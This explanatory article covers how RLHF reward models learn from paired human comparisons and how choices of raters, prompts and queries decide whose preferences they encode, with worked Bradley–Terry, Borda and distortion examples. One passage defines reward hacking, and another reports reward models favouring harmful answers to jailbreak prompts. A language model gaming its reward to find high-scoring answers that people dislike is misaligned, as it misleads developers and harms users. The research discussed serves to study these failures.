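# Whose preferences a reward model encodes: how raters, prompts and queries are sampled

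## What is a reward model, and where does sampling enter?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict how well people would like that answer. AI companies train reward models on records of people choosing between answers, then use the scores to adjust a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and still strongly influences the tone of commercial chatbots.

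Collecting "human preferences" involves choosing the raters, who compare the answers, and choosing what to show them. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers on the subject and found it still unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially where values are subjective.

### From a prompt to a tuned model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, not to answer requests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a large pretrained model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with senators, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers need some signal about which of the many possible continuations people want. Nobody can write a rule for a good answer to most requests, and good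 hand-written answers are expensive. Picking the better of two finished answers is often much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Companies publish little about how they collect these choices. As of 2026, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model has come with fully open human preference data. So one of the most useful descriptions is an old one, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They explain how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. After a first round of training on answers that contractors had written by hand, the work went like this:

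1. **Prompts.** OpenAI took most of its prompts from what customers had typed into a test page for its models, and contractors wrote the rest. The reward model's share came to about 33,000 prompts.
2. **Candidate answers.** For each prompt, language models produced between four and nine answers. A prompt with its candidate answers, before anyone has rated it, is a query.
3. **The rater's choice.** One of about 40 contractors ranked the answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair makes one comparison: the prompt, the two answers, and which of them the rater put higher.
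4. **The reward model.** The team took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer (the part that predicts the next word) and had the network output one number. They then trained it to reproduce the raters' choices. The pretrained model underneath, here a GPT-3, is the reward model's base model.
5. **Tuning.** The language model answered prompts that carried no human ratings, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, made high-scoring answers more likely.

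The quantity that the algorithm maximises in the fifth step is, on average over prompts and answers,

score − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where π is the probability that the language model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones raters compared. Liu and colleagues describe what happens otherwise: the language model finds answers that score well and that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking.

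In step five, the reward model scores the answers without any person looking at them. It was trained on the choices of about 40 contractors, which stand in for everyone's. Those choices have a large effect. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### How a choice becomes a score

The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

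P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)).

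Lambert's textbook uses the example prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One answer gently acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and some rest, while the other briskly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the gentle answer 1.2 and the brisk one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the gentle answer with probability σ(0.8), about 69%.

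If the rater picks the gentle answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the rater picks the brisk answer, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The correction is larger when the predicted probability of the rater's choice is lower. Real training adjusts the network's weights, but the effect is easier to follow if we imagine moving the two scores directly, by one full step down the slope of the loss. Picking the gentle answer raises its score by 0.31 to 1.51 and lowers the brisk answer's score by the same amount to 0.09, so the predicted probability for the gentle answer rises to about 81%. Picking the brisk answer instead lowers the gentle answer's score by 0.69 to 0.51 and raises the brisk answer's to 1.09. The brisk answer now scores higher, and the predicted probability for the gentle answer falls to about 36%. In practice, a single choice has much less effect because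 thousands of other comparisons also adjust the same weights.

The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good. OpenAI had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The formula also has no term for the person choosing. Liu and colleagues note that it treats all raters as sharing one underlying preference, so when raters disagree, the size of the gap reflects how they split.

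### Training without a reward model, or without a rater

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model tuned as in step five already contains a score for each answer. That score is β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap. Putting this expression into the loss above therefore lets one train the language model directly on the comparisons.

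DPO raises the same question of whose preferences count, because it uses the same comparisons and formula. It is simpler to run and takes less compute, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals (2026)*, a review, describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

AI feedback keeps the comparisons but replaces the human rater with a language model. In its best-known form, Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022), the model judges answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. People still choose the principles, in some projects with public input, and the model's own training also affects its judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls AI feedback a major new trend. In one current variant, a model checks answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) used this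 method to train a Qwen model on 1,204 health prompts, with a Gemini model as the grader.

How much developers still rely on human raters in 2026 is unclear. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that academic studies find AI-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes a common compromise, in which AI judges handle routine comparisons and people handle the hard or high-stakes ones. For mathematics and code, developers now often use automatic checks of correctness as the reward. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to RLHF, because a checker that can verify a proof cannot judge tone or tact.

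### The four sampling choices

Every pipeline with human raters requires four sampling decisions: which people rate, which prompts they see, which candidate answers appear under each prompt, and how the developer picks queries from the pool. Each can change the score of the gentle answer to the panicking presenter, even if the formula and the network stay the same.

The choice of raters can reverse which answer the reward model favours. If seven in ten raters in one pool pick the gentle answer, the reward gap that best fits their choices is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in that answer's favour. If only four in ten pick it in another pool, the best-fitting gap is −0.41, and tuning pushes the language model towards briskness instead.

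The prompts matter even when the raters stay the same. OpenAI reports that 45.6% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data asked for a piece of text, such as a story, and 8.4% were chat. If a pool of prompts included none from anxious users, the reward model would still score the two replies to the presenter, extrapolating from what raters preferred on other prompts. If those prompts asked for product descriptions and explanations of code, where raters prefer replies without padding, the brisk reply might well score higher even though no rater had judged a case like it.

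Raters can only express a preference between the candidate answers they are shown. If both replies are gentle and one is five times as long, the rater's choice provides information about length but hardly any about warmth. The rater can't choose a reply that no language model produced, such as one that asks what the talk is about. A rater who thinks both replies are poor still raises the score of one of them, because training uses only the difference between the two scores.

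The last decision is how to pick queries. A developer with 100,000 logged prompts and a budget for rating 10,000 has to leave most of them out. Under random query sampling, prompts like the panicking presenter's appear about as often as they do in the logs. Uncertainty-driven selection, also known as active learning, picks the queries whose ratings should teach the model most, which tend to be those where its prediction is close to even. If the half-trained model already gives the gentle answer a 97% chance of being preferred, this rule will probably skip the query, and raters who would have chosen the brisk answer can't correct the prediction. Liu and colleagues also describe rules that choose the rater along with the query, so the first and fourth decisions can be made together.

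### Random queries, random people

"Random sampling" can refer to the queries or to the people, and the two are easy to confuse. In the active learning literature, it means the baseline that picks queries for rating at random, regardless of how the raters are chosen. A company could draw 10,000 queries at random and send them all to the same 40 contractors, or draw 1,000 adults at random from the electoral roll and show them all the same 20 hand-picked queries.

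InstructGPT's raters had to pass a screening test, so they were not a random sample of any public. Its prompts did not come from a random sample of users either. Ouyang and colleagues report that for most of the project, customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees.

A random sample of raters represents the population it was drawn from, which may be just the workers on one crowdwork site. To represent a chosen population, the developer has to specify that population and the traits to match, then select or weight raters until the sample matches it on those traits.

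### Whose judgement the rater gives

Ratings from even a perfectly representative sample may not reflect what the public prefers, because raters are often not asked for their own preferences. A developer can ask them which reply to the presenter they like better, or which reply better follows a guideline that says the assistant should be warm but brief. In the second case, raters are applying someone else's taste. Coyne calls this *extension*, because raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves, and the designers may overrule ratings they consider wrong. He contrasts this with two other roles, in which raters supply independent evidence or have authority of their own because they represent a wider population.

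Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, with good reason. OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. Coyne notes that an Anthropic team working on RLHF in the same year mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

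Some evidence suggests that instructions of this kind affect the finished model. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes listing several possible answers to a simple question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows, which the reward model then learned. They did not test this by giving the same raters different instructions. They did, however, change the instructions between stages. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders and be following instructions both times. Either way, the comparison is recorded as a prompt, two answers and a choice, and the Bradley–Terry loss is the same whether that choice reflects the rater's own taste or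 the instructions.

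## What does one reward model learn when raters disagree?

The Bradley–Terry model has no term for the rater, so when raters disagree, the reward gap it learns between two responses depends on how many comparisons each side supplied.

Suppose two groups of raters judge the replies to the panicking presenter. Call the gentle reply A and the brisk reply B. A member of group 1 picks A with probability 0.9, and a member of group 2 picks it with probability 0.2. If group 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons, A wins a share of

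0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this average over raters the pooled win probability. For a pooled rate p, the average Bradley–Terry loss at a score gap of d is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the pooled rate, at d = log(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 0.62 gives a gap of +0.49, which favours A. If group 1 supplies only 30% of the comparisons, the rate falls to 0.41 and the gap to −0.36, which favours B. The gap changes sign when group 1's share drops below about 43%, where the pooled rate is 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.2 ≈ 0.5.

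Each rater's preferences are the same across these cases. A developer who hires through a different crowdwork site, or weights the raters differently, could cross the 43% threshold and change the assistant's manner without intending to.

The pooled gap also differs from the average of the two groups' separate gaps. A reward model trained only on group 1 would learn a gap of +2.20, and one trained only on group 2 would learn a gap of −1.39.

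| Group 1's share | Pooled rate for A | Gap learned from pooled choices | Average of the groups' own gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.62 | +0.49 | +0.76 |
| 43% | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| 40% | 0.48 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| 30% | 0.41 | −0.36 | −0.31 |

At a 40% share, the reward model prefers B although the average gap favours A. Pooling averages probabilities, and a probability can't rise above 1 however strongly someone feels, so strong preferences lose some of their weight. (This takes the gaps as measures of strength. Group 1 might simply be more consistent.)

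### A third answer can reorder the other two

The pooled score follows the majority of choices when there are two answers, but may not when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

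The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The rule turns up here because, at the best fit, the win rates that the scores predict for an answer have the same total as its observed win rates. An answer with a higher total therefore needs a higher score, regardless of which rivals it beat.

Add a third reply to the presenter, C, a single curt line telling the user to practise once and go to bed. Of the raters, 55% rank A over B over C. The other 45% want brevity and rank B over C over A. If everyone always chooses according to their ranking, the win rates are:

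| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gentle) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B (brisk) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C (curt) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

A beats each rival head to head, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, but B has the highest average win rate. If raters see all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put B 0.53 above A, and C 0.99 below A. The model then predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. No three scores can reproduce all the win rates in the table, and the best fit puts B above A because every rater prefers B to C.

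If raters never see C, A ranks above B by 0.20. Otherwise, the result depends on how often C appears. When the two answers in each query are drawn independently from a common pool, B ranks above A once C makes up more than 10% of that pool.

Many people would call B the better compromise, since every rater puts it first or second while 45% put A last. But an ordering of A and B that depends on how often a language model happened to write C is harder to defend.

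*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and to unequal sampling. In one of its examples, raising a third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons.

To see how often this might happen with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer option, and recomputed the Borda ranking under different sampling mixes. The ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed for 136. For half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the options were sampled equally,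 "not too likely" came first, although it was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning. The respondents never compared options in pairs, so the 20% depends on a model of how they would have chosen, and it is at best a rough guide to chatbot data.

Raters can also exploit a Borda count. Suppose the 55% who like the gentle reply claim to prefer C to B. B's average falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with its unchanged 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. Misreporting only works if raters know roughly how the others will choose, so a contractor who sees one query at a time would struggle to do it.

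The voting analogy also has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as the data comes in. The exact theorem therefore describes an idealised reward model, whereas a real one must also use the same weights for thousands of prompts.

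### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

The pooled score doesn't always track average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the low-income minority needs that information badly. Including it does more good on average, yet most choices favour leaving it out, so the assistant learns to omit it.

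Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if disagreement spreads the ratings of every answer in the same way, like random noise of a fixed size. The two rankings can differ when some answers are divisive and others are not. Average utility is not always the better target, since it gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences, which they warn could be dangerous.

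A developer who wants the raters' average preference can't recover it from anonymous comparisons, whatever the training method. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for raters who always pick the answer they like more, and Shirali and colleagues proved it for any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry.

The pooled rate of 0.62 could come from the 60/40 mix of groups above, from a uniform population in which everyone picks A with probability 0.62, or from a population in which 62% of people always pick A and 38% always pick B. With only one choice per person, the data look the same in all three cases.

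A second choice from the same person helps distinguish the three populations. Suppose each rater judges A against B twice, and the two choices are independent given the rater's taste. The chance of picking A both times is 0.38 in the uniform population, 0.50 in the 60/40 mix and 0.62 in the fully divided population. Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct DPO. The data must link two labels to the same person, but needn't identify that person or their group. A model can use these pairs to estimate how much the score gap varies between people, and the correction uses that variance. The result still only approximates the average.

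*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) takes another approach that keeps raters fully anonymous. It models a choice as the result of evidence building up to a threshold, so a fast decision indicates a strong preference. Under that model, choices and response times together are enough to estimate the population's average preference. For this to work, the rating tool has to record response times, and those times have to reflect strength of preference. I doubt the second condition generally holds for chatbot answers, since a rater may take longer simply because one answer is five times as long as the other.

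### How much average benefit can go missing

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility. They assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that a user prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))), where k sets how reliably choices follow utility. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method delivers, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

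When each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

even with unlimited users. Gölz and colleagues illustrate this with a user who picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. That gives k ≈ 4.6 and a bound of about 2.34, so in the worst case users get well under half the benefit they could have had.

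The proof uses a population like this one. For 19% of users, one special answer is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the other 81%, the special answer is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1. At k = 4.6, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for the rest, but users' choices don't distinguish it from the others. Minority members care ten times as much as majority members, but each comparison still yields only one choice.

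RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the language model may drift from its starting point, tuning moves towards the Borda winner, and the guaranteed distortion is between 2.34 and its square, about 5.5. With a drift limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues build a case with three answers, in which raters see answer c in nearly every comparison although the untuned language model hardly ever produces it. The scores of answers a and b therefore depend mainly on comparisons with c. A tiny minority loves b, while the large majority likes c best and a a little. They choose the size of the minority so that b beats c slightly more often than a does. The drift limit stops tuning from raising the probability of c very far, so tuning shifts nearly all the probability to b, which only the tiny minority wants.

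The distortion of RLHF can be unlimited if the two answers in a query are not drawn independently. These results are worst cases, though, and they depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. That case is closer to ordinary practice, where a developer's own models write the candidate answers, so the exponential result doesn't show that distortion in deployed systems is anywhere near that large.

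An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion in all of these settings. Instead of scoring each answer, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average. It needs only win rates between pairs of answers, with no information about raters. For the three replies to the presenter, it would always choose A, since A beats both of the others. Despite its better guarantee, Nash learning isn't better for every population. If the 55% like B almost as much as A, then B, which the Borda count picked, gives more average benefit.

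### Giving each answer a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement in the output. In one version of their method, the reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of score levels. In both, the spread stands for rater disagreement and other hidden context, and it should remain however much data the developer collects. It does not measure model uncertainty.

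They tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which instruction applied. They then measured the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explained. For the first version, that share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data but fell to 0.53 on the two combined, which correctly indicated that the raters' instructions differed in a way hidden from the model.

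The same experiment looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. For the version with fixed score levels, the rate was 32.1% when the researchers ranked answers by their mean score and 13.4% when they ranked them by the bottom 1% of each answer's score distribution. With the second ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The gain on jailbreaks therefore came from the cautious ranking rule, which the distribution made possible.

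A rule that marks down contested answers suits conflicts between helpfulness and harm better than conflicts between groups of people. Information about the Pell Grant has a wide spread of scores because a minority values it so highly, so the rule could push it even lower. The experiment also varied the instructions rather than the raters, so it is only indirect evidence that the method finds disagreement between people.

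This remedy needs only ordinary anonymous comparisons as training data, but those comparisons can't determine the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. To set the scale, the paper adds two yes-or-no labels for some answers, recording whether their quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. In a simulation, the extra labels allowed the model to recover both the mean and the spread.

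A simpler way to measure a split is to send the same query to several raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges to report the share of people who would prefer an answer, and shows that the average of m labels is an unbiased target whose variance shrinks as 1/m. Precise estimates get expensive because they need many raters. If the true share is 0.62, the standard error is 15 percentage points with ten raters and 5 with a hundred. Even an exact share doesn't show which people prefer which answer.

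### Separate scores for raters or groups

If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, the assistant can give each group a different answer. In the 60/40 mix, showing A to everyone gives people their preferred answer 62% of the time. Showing A to group 1 and B to group 2 raises that to 86%.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a reward model that can score the same answer differently for different raters. A shared network turns each answer into a list of features, and the score is a weighted sum of those features, with separate weights for each rater. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using a few of that user's choices between answers. Every comparison in the training data needs a rater ID, but the ID doesn't have to include the rater's name.

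Their analysis also suggests how to divide comparisons among raters. It bounds the gap between training error and error across the whole population. The bound shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, but not when that number is fixed, however many comparisons each rater makes. A team like InstructGPT's, with about 40 contractors, therefore can't make up for having few raters by giving each one more work. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater.

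That advice conflicts with the need to link each rater's labels. If every rater makes only one choice, rater IDs add no information, and the three populations behind the 0.62 are again indistinguishable. The bound concerns how well the training error reflects the population, so it doesn't guarantee that a model can recover individual tastes. A practical design probably needs many raters with at least a handful of comparisons each. Barreto and colleagues find that if people mostly agree, a personalised model may need more data than a shared one to reach the same error.

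Learning the preferences of groups takes less data than learning those of individuals, but someone has to define the groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning so that the distortion guarantee holds for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. One comparison per user is enough if the developer knows which groups each user belongs to, both in training and when the assistant answers. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one, so a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons as one that makes up 10%.

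Brodkey and colleagues tried this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This fits their theory, which predicts the largest gains when members of a group share a favourite, but the result comes from simulated comparisons of four coffees, a far simpler choice than one among chatbot answers.

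Sometimes a developer needs one answer for everyone, such as on a question of fact or safety. Separate scores can still help, because the developer can average them. Shirali and colleagues found that a DPO-style method can skip the separate models if one member of each group labels every query, but only by learning from the queries on which all groups agree.

The two groups above show why this works. If both are equally large, both representatives pick A with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and both pick B with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.81, which is the sum of the groups' gaps, +2.20 and −1.39. But the method discards the other 74% of queries, on which the representatives disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, no consistent loss of this kind can use those queries. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three invented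 user types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Training a reward model for each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding queries, but it requires several models and enough labelled data for each.

### Protecting the worst-off group

An average can still leave a small group badly served. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) replaces it with a maximin objective, taken from egalitarian theories of social choice. The language model is trained to maximise the average reward of whichever group fares worst, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. A group therefore counts the same whether it contains 60% of raters or 5%. This gives a great deal of influence to whoever draws up the list of groups, because a faction listed separately can lower the minimum that training tries to raise.

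The method needs a separate reward model for each group, so it needs either group labels or enough comparisons linked to each rater to infer the groups. Gölz and colleagues consider it hopeless to cluster unlabelled users when each may supply only one comparison.

Even with perfect group labels, the data lack something a maximin rule needs. The rule compares one group's reward level with another's, but raters' comparisons determine only the differences between rewards within a group. In the two-group example, without the drift penalty, the groups' average rewards are equal when the assistant gives reply A 39% of the time if each group's less-liked reply is scored as zero, or 61% of the time if each group's favourite is. Both conventions fit the recorded choices equally well.

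Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under weak conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine group rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices, because the unknown constants cancel. Maximin can give different rankings, so a developer who wants to use it has to collect data other than comparisons, such as ratings of whether each answer is good enough, and assume that "good enough" means the same thing to both groups.

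## Who are the raters, and how should they be drawn?

In the two-group example, group 1's share of the comparisons determined which reply the reward model preferred. In practice, each group's share depends on where a company advertises the rating work and which applicants it rejects.

### Three early datasets

OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies workers for AI training. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. According to Coyne, applicants ranked model answers, flagged sensitive passages and wrote replies to delicate prompts for the researchers to grade. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant.

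Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous demographic survey. About 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

On average, two of these contractors preferred the same answer 72.6% of the time. If every query had split them in the same proportion, about 84% would have preferred one answer and 16% the other, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect careless work. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The screening test doesn't seem to have raised agreement either, as a second group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

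Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular contractors. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on raters whose choices were in the training data. This small drop is reassuring for OpenAI's purposes, but the group left out had come through the same vendors and screening. The test therefore doesn't show how well the scores would predict the choices of people outside that pool, such as pensioners who don't use Upwork.

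Anthropic's team, which published its data on helpfulness and harmlessness in the same year, picked workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Coyne quotes its paper as saying that the team did not filter workers by agreement, apart from banning a few whose work was very poor. The team hoped that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. By Anthropic's account, its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The average rater there might well have failed OpenAI's screening, though the two tests differed.

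OpenAssistant, an open project that released its data in 2023, had more than 13,000 volunteers write prompts and replies and rate one another's work on a public website. In a survey of 226 of them, about nine in ten were men, and the median age was 26. Open recruitment had drawn people who already liked using chatbots. The volunteers far outnumbered OpenAI's contractors, but their balance of men and women was much less representative of almost any public than that of the contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, who were close to evenly split.

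### What companies disclose in 2026

OpenAI's survey of 19 contractors was limited, but it did describe the raters. Recent public statements mostly address users' privacy. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users whose settings allow it, and said it removes account identifiers first. Neither company's statement gives the raters' ages, nationalities or politics.

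Job advertisements and press reports give a few details about raters. In a closed listing, *Generalists is no longer accepting applications*, Mercor, a company that hires raters for AI developers, asks for a professional or academic background in any field and quotes $40 to $70 an hour for most contracts. At Google's contractor GlobalLogic, the specialists known as "super raters" were at first mostly teachers, according to a 2025 Guardian report excerpted in sociologist Antonio Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* puts the number of people doing AI training work in the hundreds of thousands.

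This evidence suggests that the raters have more education than the public and a good command of written English. It is too patchy to support a more exact description.

### The people who rate ChatGPT's replies

The fullest recent account is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents. Cox reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real conversations from ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million users. The contractors see a user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests and possible location. They then write down what the user seems to want, and rate and criticise a set of replies.

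Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes the procedure in more detail. The contractor reads four replies to each prompt and must note at least three points on which they meet or miss the behaviour expected of the model. The contractor then scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). The criteria mostly concern manner. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that raters mark down flattery, emojis and a patronising tone. ChatGPT may tell a user "I found some information" but may not open a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". Raters flag obvious mistakes but otherwise don't assess factual accuracy.

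A 1–7 score contains information that a comparison lacks. Suppose four replies to the panicking presenter score 2, 2, 2 and 1. Converting these scores to comparisons gives three wins and three ties, which don't show that all four replies were poor. But the conversion also removes differences in how raters use the scale, which is useful because one person's 5 may be another's 6.

One rater in North America, who earns more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. For a reward model, the problems with the guidelines matter more than the boredom. InstructGPT's instructions also changed between training and evaluation. If guidelines change while training data is still being collected, the change becomes hidden context unless each record includes the guideline version.

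OpenAI said that it filters personal information out of conversations, but acknowledged that some can get through. When 404 Media asked where it had told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer before publication and pointed to a help page afterwards. Tom's Hardware found that the notice on that page was at least two years old. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

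### When a chatbot does the rating

Eight days after the first story, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that employers had fired several of these contractors for letting AI do their work. He spoke to three people on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One of them admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

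No one has published how often raters use AI to do their work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but that is an impression from inside one group. The number who escape notice is even harder to estimate because the checks are informal. An internal document tells the people who review raters' work to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI detection tools, which it describes as unreliable. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers are not allowed to use Grammarly or AI translation, a rule that presumably favours people who already write fluent English.

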